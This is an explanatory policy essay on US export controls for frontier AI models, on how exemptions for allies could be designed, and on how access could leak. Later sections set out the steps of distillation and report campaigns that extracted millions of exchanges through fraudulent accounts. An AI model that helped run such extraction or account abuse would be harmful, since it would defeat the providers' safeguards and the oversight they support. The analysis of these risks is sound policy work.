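With a named list, officials approve organisations one at a time. They can ask each applicant about its owners and security, and remove one organisation without downgrading its whole country. But this takes time, and organisations that officials already know are likely to be approved first. The drafters also have to say which people in each organisation the exemption covers.

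### Four difficult users

Suppose BIS requires a licence for all foreign use of Mythos 5 but exempts allies, and that Britain, Germany, France and Canada count as allies while China and India do not. Four users then ask for access:

- A Chinese citizen on a work visa is a security analyst at a British-owned bank in London.
- A machinery maker in Stuttgart has mostly German staff but belongs to a group with its headquarters in Shanghai.
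- A French citizen on a temporary visa does research at an American start-up in San Francisco.
- An Indian citizen living in Ottawa on a work permit maintains software for a Canadian ministry, but her employer is a contractor with its headquarters in Bangalore.

| User | Country of use | Headquarters | Nationality | Named list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese analyst, London bank | Exempt | Exempt if the rule covers staff | Not exempt | Exempt if the bank is listed and the rule covers staff |
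| Chinese-owned company, Stuttgart | Exempt | Not exempt | German staff exempt | Exempt only if listed |
| French researcher, San Francisco | Depends on drafting | Exempt if the rule covers staff | Exempt | Exempt if the start-up is listed and the rule covers staff |
| Indian contractor, Canadian ministry | Exempt while in Canada | Probably not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if the ministry is listed and the rule covers contractors |

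Under a country test, the Stuttgart company gets the same access as any other German manufacturer, even though its Shanghai parent can appoint its managers and ask for its files. The headquarters test for chips, which BIS restated in May 2026 according to Greenberg Traurig, deals with this problem.

A nationality test gives the strangest results for these two businesses. Most of the Stuttgart staff would individually get access because they are German, even though they work for a Chinese group. The analyst in London would be denied access even if the bank had checked her background and supervised her work.

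Whether a country test exempts the French researcher depends on its wording, because he is already in the United States. An exemption for "exports to France" would cover him, since BIS treats a release to him in San Francisco as an export to France. He would not qualify if the exemption were limited to people physically in France. The drafters could add the United States to the list of exempt locations, but that would also exempt every other foreigner in the country.

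The Indian contractor works for the ministry but is not its employee. A country test covers her when she works in Ottawa but not when she logs in from her parents' house in Bangalore. The other tests would leave her out unless the drafters had provided for contractors. Governments use many contractors for the kind of software maintenance that Mythos 5 is good at.

No single test gives a sensible answer for all four users, so real exemptions usually combine two or more.

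### The 2025 diffusion rule and its 18 partners

A week before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted allies mainly based on where a company was headquartered. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced models, to any country. The entry for weights, 4E091, covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

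BIS said it controlled weights so strictly because someone who holds them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards and can copy them endlessly. It wrote that a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities" of the model. BIS therefore planned to refuse most licence applications.

It made an exception for companies from 18 partners. Five were in Asia and the Pacific: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The others were Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. The list differed from that of America's treaty allies. It included Taiwan,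 which has no defence treaty with the United States, but left out Poland and Portugal, which belong to NATO, and 15 other members of the European Union.

The exception for weights depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. A French bank could have installed a controlled model at its Warsaw branch without a licence, but a Polish bank would have needed one to install the same model at its Paris branch. Companies from the 18 partners could hold weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. For chips, BIS also required the buyer to be located in one of the listed places.

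The exception mattered even to allied companies that never bought an American model, because BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips subject to its controls. A developer in Lyon that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips and kept the weights private would have needed the exception to send them to its own office in Warsaw. It would have needed an American licence to install the model at a Polish customer's data centre, and BIS would normally have refused one.

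#### Security conditions

BIS wrote that some risk of theft or diversion remained "even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country with strong export controls. An exporter could use the exception to send weights to a company from one of the 18 partners only if the company met security standards close to those for sensitive American government data.

The recipient had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and monitor how much data left through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the recipient could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For a model with 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, that speed is about 127 kilobytes a second, or roughly 20,000 words. An ordinary user would never come near it, but a service with many users could.

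The recipient also had to vet anyone with unescorted access to the data centre. The standards excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, or for any organisation on the Entity List. People who had worked for other companies from these countries faced extra checks on their remaining ties.

These checks looked at employment and connections rather than citizenship. They would have excluded a British engineer who had once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, but could have cleared a Chinese citizen who had spent her whole career at British banks. Employment and connections are a better guide to who might leak something than citizenship alone, although an intelligence service can recruit someone with a spotless work history.

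#### Employees and API users

BIS also waived the deemed-export requirement for "persons employed by" companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. An American developer could therefore have let its foreign engineers work with controlled weights without applying for a licence for each one. A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), uses a narrower phrase, "permanent regular employees", which would leave out temporary staff as well as contractors.

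Under the rule, the analyst at the London bank and the French researcher could each have seen model weights if their employer held a copy and they were permanent staff. The Stuttgart company could not have received the weights. The Indian contractor would probably have needed a licence, because her employer was neither American nor from one of the 18 partners.

All four could have used the same model through an API. BIS said it was controlling the location of weights and large groups of chips so that people around the world could keep using advanced models, and the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on apps and APIs. Under the conditions for approved data centres, BIS would restrict API access there only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

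The diffusion rule is only a partial precedent for exempting allies from a rule on access. In January 2025, BIS exempted allied companies from a control on owning a copy of a model. It saw no need to exempt ordinary users because the rule did not restrict them.

#### Withdrawal before enforcement

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a memo by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS also objected that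 the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks.

The second complaint would apply to any exemption based on a list of countries. When the United States names 18 partners, every other friendly government learns that it was left out. BIS had tried to soften this for chips by letting a country outside the list buy a limited quantity through 2027, about 50,000 high-end chips by Perkins Coie's estimate. The country could double that limit by giving the United States security assurances. This gave governments a reason to tighten their own controls, but doing so did not get them onto the list.

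The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips, and stated that it had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts, including an exception for companies that manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology. BIS removed the entry for weights and the exception for the 18 partners. No exporter ever had to rely on that exception, so experience doesn't show whether it would have kept weights from being diverted.

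### The list of 26 June 2026

When Lutnick first relaxed the June order, he exempted a list of named entities. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, so its engineers on work visas could use the model again.

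Lutnick called the approved organisations "trusted partners" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Reddie describes the recipients as major US firms and government agencies. The letter therefore did little for allied governments and companies, although it helped many citizens of allied countries who worked for American organisations.

The wording did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. A Chinese citizen at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 without a licence, but an unlisted British ministry needed one. This looks odd because Lutnick had justified the order by the risk from foreign military intelligence. It makes more sense if officials were relying on each listed organisation to know its staff and control what they did with the model.

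Companies often hire outside security firms, whose employees do the testing, to find flaws in their software. If any of those employees were foreign and their firm was not on the list, Anthropic apparently still needed a licence to give them access. The same would be true of the Indian contractor in Ottawa, even if Lutnick had listed the Canadian ministry. Drafters could cover such people by exempting named contractors who work under the listed organisation's supervision and use its accounts.

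A list suited Mythos 5 because few organisations had ever had access to it. It would not work for Fable 5, which has hundreds of millions of potential users. A list also requires officials and the developer to agree on whom to trust, and they had already disagreed about the South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. South Korea was one of the 18 partners in the diffusion rule, so an exemption by country could have given the same company access without anyone reviewing it.

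The list was in use for only four days before Commerce withdrew the whole requirement.

### The G7 proposal for "trusted partners"

Allied governments had asked for something broader. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in mid-June, delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted American models, according to three diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). One of the sources said the delegates had raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner.

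The proposal was at an early stage, and one source said that the partners could be either countries or companies. If Germany as a whole were a trusted partner, the Chinese-owned company in Stuttgart might qualify. Officials could exclude that company if they chose partners company by company, but a German hospital would then have to wait for approval. The diplomats did not say whether foreign employees would be covered, and they expected no public statement from the summit on the matter.

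European governments asked for access to Mythos, and the European Union wanted to use it to study the risk to banks. Security experts thought Mythos could greatly speed up attacks on banks' systems, but no European bank had yet received it, according to Rose and colleagues.

No agreed G7 scheme had been reported by early December 2026. Ten days after the talks, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter, but he was referring to a list he had drawn up himself, apparently of American organisations. Once Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, the G7 countries no longer had a ban to seek an exemption from. Access to Mythos 5 still depended on case-by-case talks between Anthropic and the US government.

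### Canada's exemption for arms

The United States has exempted allies from controls on weapons for much longer. For decades, the State Department has let American companies send many unclassified military items to Canada without a licence, because the two countries' defence industries are closely connected. The exemption is part of the ITAR, the department's rules on arms exports.

In April 1999, the State Department cut the exemption back sharply. American officials worried that buyers were using Canada to obtain military items for countries that could not have bought them directly. Canadian law also put few limits on who inside Canada could handle the items. An American exporter could legally ship a component to a company in Montreal, and the State Department had no assurance that anyone had checked the company or its staff.

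Canada responded in 2000 by amending the Defence Production Act to control who may examine, possess or transfer certain military goods and technology within the country. Companies that handle them must register with the government and assess the employees who have access. Handling them without being registered or exempt is a crime. The State Department restored much of the exemption in 2001, though some sensitive items still needed a licence.

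Under the restored exemption, the item generally had to be for use in Canada, and the recipient had to be registered there. Registered individuals could be Canadian citizens or permanent residents, but the State Department excluded dual citizens of Canada and a country under an American arms embargo. The Indian contractor in Ottawa would not qualify on a temporary work permit, nor would a Canadian engineer who also held Chinese citizenship, even if he had lived in Canada since childhood.

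GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the episode in 2002 in *Lessons to Be Learned from the Country Export Exemption*, when the State Department was considering similar terms for other allies. It advised officials to agree in advance with each partner country on what both would control, to monitor how companies used an exemption, and to make sure they could enforce its terms. Enforcement is harder without licences because nobody reviews the buyer before the shipment and investigators have fewer documents.

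This history shows that goods can leak through a close ally, but not how often they did, because an exemption also removes the licence applications that officials could use to count shipments. It also shows that an ally can regain an exemption by fixing a specific weakness in its law, although Canadian companies faced the tighter rules for about two years in the meantime.

Canada's solution would work fairly well for model weights. An allied government could require companies to register before they hold a copy, and make it a crime to pass the copy to anyone unregistered. Hosted access would need a different rule, because the registered company has no copy to guard. The law would have to stop the company from sharing its account or running prompts for anyone else, and the provider would usually be better placed than the Canadian government to notice either.

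### The AUKUS exemption

The United States made its newest large exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, its partners in the AUKUS security pact of 2021. Treaties it signed with both countries in 2007 had already let approved companies trade many military items without licences. By most accounts, companies made little use of the treaties, because the list of excluded items was long and the paperwork could be as much trouble as applying for a licence.

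In December 2023, Congress told the administration to create a broader exemption if the two countries had export controls comparable to America's. The State Department decided in August 2024 that they did, and its rule took effect on 1 September. An exporter can use the exemption if it meets three main conditions:

- The transfer takes place to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Everyone involved is either an American company registered with the State Department or an "authorised user", an organisation in Australia or Britain that has enrolled through its own government and passed American checks.
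- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List, which covers, among other things, much missile technology and some stealth technology.

Australia also had to tighten its own law, which its parliament did in 2024. Since March 2025 it has been an offence to supply certain controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit, much like a deemed export under American law. Australia exempted citizens and permanent residents of 25 countries. A supplier can therefore give a French engineer in Adelaide some technology that it would need a permit to give a Chinese or Indian colleague. Australia adopted this exemption by nationality partly to qualify for an American exemption that relies on location and a list.

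The Australian government expected the exemption to cover more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had previously needed a licence under the ITAR. That is the share companies could send without a licence, and the share they actually send that way may be much smaller, as it was under the 2007 treaties. It is also too early to know much about diversion under the exemption, because investigators often discover diversion years after a shipment.

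An AUKUS-style exemption could work for Mythos 5. The British government knows which banks, hospitals and power companies most need to test their software, and could nominate them as authorised users. American officials would check the names and reject any they distrusted. They could also keep the most dangerous functions on an excluded list, so a British bank could look for flaws in its own code but would still need a licence for help writing attacks. Ordinary subscribers to Fable 5 could not go through such a process, and the flaw that Amazon found would not have justified requiring it.

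### What allies can control themselves

Canada and Australia both had to change their laws to satisfy Washington, which many other allies would find harder to do. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study of chips and AI by the think tank CSIS, compares American export control powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It finds that these allies can generally add items to their control lists but have much weaker powers over particular buyers, uses and services.

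Most of allies' control lists come from international agreements. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which all members must agree to any addition. Russia is a member, and CSIS says a new item can take up to three years to add even in good conditions. Allies can also act alone. EU countries may control unlisted items for public security, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023 to require licences for some chipmaking machines. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list the same year under a 1949 law.

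The Netherlands or Japan could probably list model weights in the same way, because weights are a file and sending a file abroad counts as exporting under most countries' rules. But a national list would do little about a company that the government distrusts. The EU and its members have no equivalent of the American Entity List, according to CSIS, and have to use sanctions to restrict a particular organisation. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict particular buyers, but their powers are narrower than America's.

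Allied law is weakest on services, which include hosted access. The allies in the survey control services only when they are connected with weapons of mass destruction. If a company in Lyon bought access to Mythos 5 under an exemption and let a customer in Shanghai use it, France might struggle to treat this as an illegal export, for the same reasons that Commerce struggled to explain why access was an export from the United States. France could pass a new law, but until it did, the United States would have to rely on Anthropic to detect the resale and close the account.

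Allies also lack an equivalent of the American rule that extends export controls to foreign products made with American technology. CSIS cites a case from 2019, when Japan tightened controls on several chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which the controls did not reach. Model weights would be much easier to move than a chemical plant. If a German firm lawfully sent a copy to a subsidiary in a third country, Germany might have no power over where the subsidiary sent it next.

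A lack of legal powers only partly explains weak allied controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the authority to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment when the United States asked them to. But they announced their plans five months after the American controls of October 2022, and the restrictions took effect only in July and September 2023. Chinese buyers used the delay to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of the equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

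The United States has sometimes offered exemptions to get allies to adopt their own controls sooner. When it extended its controls to South Korean chipmaking equipment and advanced memory in December 2024, it left open the possibility of exempting South Korea if the country adopted equivalent controls. Canada had accepted a similar bargain in 2000. Washington could not yet offer clear terms for AI models because it had not decided what its own rule on access would require.

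## The argument that access leaks through allies

The State Department cut back Canada's arms exemption in 1999 because officials feared that buyers were using Canada to supply other countries. An opponent of exempting allies from controls on AI models could make a similar argument about access:

1. Some people in allied countries who may use a restricted model will pass on what they get from it.
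2. Providers and allied governments cannot reliably find these people in time.
3. What they pass on is valuable to a rival state, such as China.
4. An exemption for allies therefore adds a serious risk.
5. That risk outweighs the benefit of the exemption.

No official appears to have made this whole argument in public. This section reconstructs it from what officials and analysts have said about its parts and from what the June order implied.

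### Who has argued for each premise

Lutnick applied his fear of foreign military intelligence to users everywhere, which implies that he thought some users in allied countries might pass the models on, though he did not say so. BIS was more explicit in the 2025 diffusion rule. It warned that even a vetted allied company might let weights be diverted, but it still exempted companies from the 18 partners.

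SK Telecom, a South Korean company, is the only allied user that officials reportedly singled out. Anthropic cut off its access to Mythos before the June order. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*, a WIRED story, examines the company's alleged ties to China. SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and employed seven people. It formed a joint venture with the state-owned operator China Unicom in 2004, and its 2025 annual filing still listed an investment in the venture worth roughly $17 million. Other companies in its parent group do far more business in China. SK Telecom denies having ties to China, and Anthropic still named the company as a partner when opening a Seoul office that June, according to UPI's *Anthropic opens Seoul office amid U.S. AI restrictions*. These facts might justify a closer look at SK Telecom, but they are not evidence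 that it passed anything on.

The same episode is the main support for the claim that providers cannot find leakers. A person close to the administration told WIRED that the White House had decided it could not trust Anthropic to safeguard its most advanced technology. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, summarising the *Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic took several days to name the roughly 50 organisations it had added to the programme, and that officials began reviewing export controls during the delay.

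The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule found "an unacceptable risk of diversion" in five friendly countries, but that rule covers chips. No official seems to have said publicly that Britain, Germany or Japan cannot stop their people from leaking access to a model.

Others have also argued that leaked AI technology would be valuable to China. The think tank CNAS (2026) says that Chinese developers have a large and growing shortage of computing power, which they try to overcome by smuggling or renting chips, industrial espionage and distillation. Anthropic's essay on competition with China up to 2028 describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence and urges the United States not to make it easier for them to catch up. But the value of a leak depends on the model. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the June order was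 hard to sustain because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

Much less has been written about whether an exemption would add a serious risk. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) quoted the explanation "It's America making sure the technology is protected," which assumes that allies would protect it less well. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the "factual basis" of his finding of unacceptable risk. In S&P Global's account of the July hearing, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler did not say how much of the risk came from allies.

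No one clearly argues in public that the risk outweighs the benefit for close allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, interviewed people across the American debate about AI exports and described a camp that favours a "strategy of control". This camp believes that the risks of spreading powerful AI outweigh the benefits everywhere except in "a handful of close U.S. allies". Lutnick's June order went further than this camp, but he does not seem to have held that position for long. Three days after signing it, he was at the G7 summit discussing access for "trusted partners", an idea he pitched himself, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*.

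### What could leak

"Leakage" can mean the loss of four quite different things, and an exemption for allied subscribers would not expose all of them.

The most serious loss would be a model's weights. Ordinary subscribers never hold the weights, so letting a German hospital use Mythos 5 through an API adds little to the risk of losing them. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the real danger to the United States is the theft of unreleased models, which have no allied subscribers.

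Research know-how is what a developer's staff have learned about building a model, such as which training methods worked and which failed. A subscriber cannot get much of this by asking the model questions. An exemption for the developer's own foreign employees might expose it, but only if it lets them work on how the model is made rather than just use the finished product.

Subscribers can collect a model's answers in bulk and leak them to a rival, which can use them to train its own model, a process called distillation. The provider may notice, but it cannot take back the answers or any model trained on them.

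A subscriber can also lend or sell an account, or type in prompts for somebody else. The outsider can then use the model to do harm without copying it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group built its own software around a commercially available model.

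An outsider using a borrowed account has access only until the provider closes it, and only at the rate the account allows. Nobody can cut off a stolen copy of the weights, but it loses its value as the rival's own models improve. Covino and Delaney, writing after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, cited estimates that China was 7 to 10 months behind the United States, so a stolen American model would have saved it about that much time.

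Officials seem to have accepted this distinction in the SK Telecom case. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that they considered export controls but held off once Anthropic revoked the company's access. If SK Telecom had held the weights, Anthropic could not have taken them back.

Closing an account doesn't undo the harm already done. Someone who borrows access to Mythos 5 for an afternoon and finds a flaw in a hospital's network can exploit the flaw until the hospital fixes it. Reddie thinks the most strategically important risks come from using advanced AI rather than possessing it. If he is right, the power to cut off access is much less useful when the provider is slow to notice a problem.

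### How likely a leak is

If each user has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking something in a given year (an invented figure, chosen to make the sums easy), then each has a 0.9999 chance of not leaking. The chance that nobody in a group of *n* users leaks is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Who has access | Users | Expected leaks a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
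| A small allied group | 200 | 0.02 | 2% |
| A large allied group | 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Domestic users only | 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| Domestic users and the large allied group | 1,050,000 | 105 | Almost 100% |

If the government excluded all 50,000 allied users, it would prevent about 5 leaks out of 105. An opponent of the exemption can fairly say that at least one of those users is almost certain to leak, but a leak was already almost certain among the domestic users.

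For borrowed use, the expected number of leaks matters more, because each extra account gives a rival more use of the model. For weights, the chance of at least one leak matters more, because a rival needs only one copy. But far fewer people can leak weights. If 200 people at an American developer can copy them, the chance of a leak at this rate is 2% a year. Giving 200 people at allied data centres the same ability raises it to 3.9%. An exemption that let allies hold weights could therefore nearly double the risk, while an exemption for subscribers to a popular model would increase leaks by only 5%.

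By the same reasoning, Mythos 5 is a harder case than Fable 5. Only a limited number of American organisations ever had access to Mythos 5, so adding many allied users could multiply the risk even if they never received the weights.

These calculations assume that leaks are independent, meaning that one user's leak does not make another's more likely. But a single dishonest reseller might expose many accounts at once. Suppose all the risk among the 50,000 allied users comes from one reseller, which has a 10% chance each year of exposing 50 accounts. The expected number of leaks is still 5, but the chance of any leak falls from 99.3% to 10%. In that case, the provider would do better to investigate the reseller than to question 50,000 customers.

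A rival's intelligence service would also adapt. If it could no longer use an account in Munich, it might look for one in Chicago, and excluding allies would then prevent fewer than five leaks.

The other assumption is that allied and domestic users leak at the same rate, which could be wrong in either direction. If allied users leaked at half the domestic rate, they would add 2.5 leaks instead of 5. To match the leaks from the million domestic users, they would have to leak at 20 times the domestic rate, or 1 user in 500. That is possible for a badly chosen group. But anyone who says that allies are the main danger needs evidence of a difference that large, unless the domestic group is small.

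### Objections and replies

One objection is that the argument applies just as well to Americans. Some of them will leak, providers cannot reliably find them, and what they leak is just as valuable. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, says Beijing has tried to "beg, borrow, and steal" from American firms at home and overseas. If the near certainty of one leak were enough to justify a ban, the government would have to ban domestic use too.

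A defender of the ban could reply that American police can investigate a suspect directly in the United States but need German help in Germany, and that allied law on hosted services is weak. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a higher rate of leaks abroad, but they do not show that the rate is 20 times higher. They also do not justify excluding a French engineer in San Francisco, whom American police can reach as easily as his colleagues. The defender could also say that the United States accepts the domestic risk because its own citizens and companies get the benefit. But then the decision depends on how much the country would gain from allied use, not only on whether a leak is possible.

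Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will leak. Even if people of one nationality were ten times as likely to leak as everyone else, their rate in this example would be 1 in 1,000, and a ban would exclude 999 harmless people for each leaker. Someone's employer, debts and contacts are probably better predictors. Officials distrusted SK Telecom because of its business ties, and the reports do not mention the citizenship of its staff. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June restrictions to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That could help it obey another order like Lutnick's, but the company still would not know which of its British users had a buyer in Shanghai.

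Links to the rival state itself are a better reason for suspicion. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out that Chinese law compels Chinese companies abroad to cooperate on state security. This is a good reason to treat the Chinese-owned manufacturer in Stuttgart differently from its neighbours, but not to exclude the neighbours as well.

#### Weighing leaks against benefits

An exemption is worth having if the extra leaks do less harm than the extra users do good. In the example, 50,000 allied users produce 5 leaks, or one for every 10,000 users, so an average leak would have to do less harm than 10,000 allied users do good. If allied users were 20 times as likely to leak, an average leak would have to do less harm than 500 of them do good.

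Comparing the benefit to permitted users with the harm from leaks helps distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, though neither can be measured precisely. Most of Fable 5's users get a modest benefit, and a rival who borrowed one of their accounts would gain little if other models can do the same things. Leaked access to Mythos 5 could do more damage, but the benefit of each permitted user could also be much larger, since a bank that repairs its software protects all its customers. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report in Arab News, says broader access would let G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China. The United States would also benefit wherever its companies depend on allied banks and networks.

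Cody's point about comparable models also weakens the case for an exemption, because allies who can get a similar model elsewhere lose less when the United States shuts them out. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), for instance, reports that the European Commission was still asking for Mythos in July but already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. If a model has close substitutes, both a leak and a ban matter less than they seem to.

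The administration has made this comparison for other AI products and decided in favour of allies. In July 2025, Trump set up a programme to sell allies packages of American chips, tools and models, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that companies selected for it get faster reviews of their export licences. Officials may have good reasons to treat Mythos 5 differently, but those reasons would have to be specific to Mythos 5, because the risk that some ally will leak applies to the whole programme.

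#### How vetting changes the risk

The rate of leaks also depends on whom the government lets in. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 allied users each have a 1-in-100 chance of leaking and the rest have none. The expected number of leaks is again 5. If officials can identify and exclude 400 of those 500, the expected number falls to 1, and the chance of at least one leak falls from 99.3% to about 63%. They would have to turn away 40,000 users at random to get the same result.

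Lutnick withdrew the June controls after a new evaluation, implicitly accepting that the risk can change. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards by then, but its allied customers were the same.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the government to favour close allies, including Japan and South Korea, in AI exports, but on strict conditions. The government would consider whether a country monitors investment by foreign adversaries and keeps intruders out of university laboratories. Participating firms would have to disclose any stake of 10% or more held by someone under a foreign adversary's control, or 5% in sensitive sectors such as defence. Security standards would also cover contractors' systems, which Chinese hackers have targeted.

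These conditions would catch only some risks. The ties that WIRED found at SK Telecom were mostly the company's own investments in China, so a rule about Chinese owners would not have flagged them. Officials would also need to ask about joint ventures and sister companies, and decide what level of ties to China should disqualify a company. A threshold as low as seven employees in China would exclude most multinationals.

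RUSI sees reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access than the public, but asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused. Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for a hostile applicant to prepare, but also makes mistakes harder to correct. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape the controls so that everyone applies similar standards. A role in shaping the controls would give allied governments a reason to do some of the checking themselves, and they know their own companies better than Washington does.

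A user who passes every check can still be bribed or hacked later, so users need monitoring as well as vetting. Reddie favours layers of protection, including safeguards in the model, checks on users and government oversight, to make misuse harder, though not impossible. Providers could also limit what can leak. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible system in which different countries get different versions of the same hosted model. Someone who stole an account would then get only the version its owner was allowed to use.

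## Foreign users, resold accounts and distillation

Chinese AI companies have already used other people's accounts to access American models on a large scale. The best-documented purpose is distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the answers of a stronger model (the teacher).

### How distillation works

A developer that wants its student to write better code might go through these steps:

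1. It collects a large set of coding problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if it can get it.
3. It discards the bad answers. With code, it can run each program and keep the ones that work.
4. It trains the student on the remaining problems and answers, adjusting the weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer.
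5. It tests the student, finds out what it still does badly, and collects more problems of that kind.

In the fourth step, the developer tries to reduce a number called the loss. For each token of the teacher's answer, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave that token. If training raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls from about 0.69 to about 0.11.

A company that distils its own model can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. A customer usually sees only the token the teacher produced, so each answer provides less information and the customer needs more of them. Each answer also covers only one problem, and a general-purpose student must be trained on thousands of kinds of task.

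Some developers also use the teacher to grade the student's work, which takes even more queries. If a student makes eight attempts at each of 50,000 problems and the teacher grades every attempt, the grading takes 400,000 queries.

Much distillation is legitimate. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own premium image generator into smaller versions. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train a competitor.

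### How much a student learns from a few answers

A small set of one model's answers can be enough to improve another model. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected a Google model's reasoning on 59,000 questions, then picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on those 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised its score on a 30-question mathematics contest from 8 to 15. Training on all 59,000 gave a score of 16, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 11.

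The contest is short, so a difference of one or two questions means little. The researchers also had to collect the 59,000 answers before they could pick the best 1,000. The Qwen model was already good at mathematics, so the Google model's answers may mainly have trained it to reason for longer.

An older experiment, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), was less successful. Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tests of skills that the training answers did not cover.

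Both experiments used models much weaker than today's. Together they suggest that a few thousand answers can improve a skill the student model nearly has, but that improving a model's general ability takes far more. A limit on bulk collection would therefore do more to prevent broad copying than to prevent the copying of one narrow skill.

### What Anthropic and other companies reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

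| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | The data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

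MiniMax was still collecting answers from Anthropic's models when Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic reported a larger campaign in June. In a letter to two senators, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Reuters, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, AsiaOne, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

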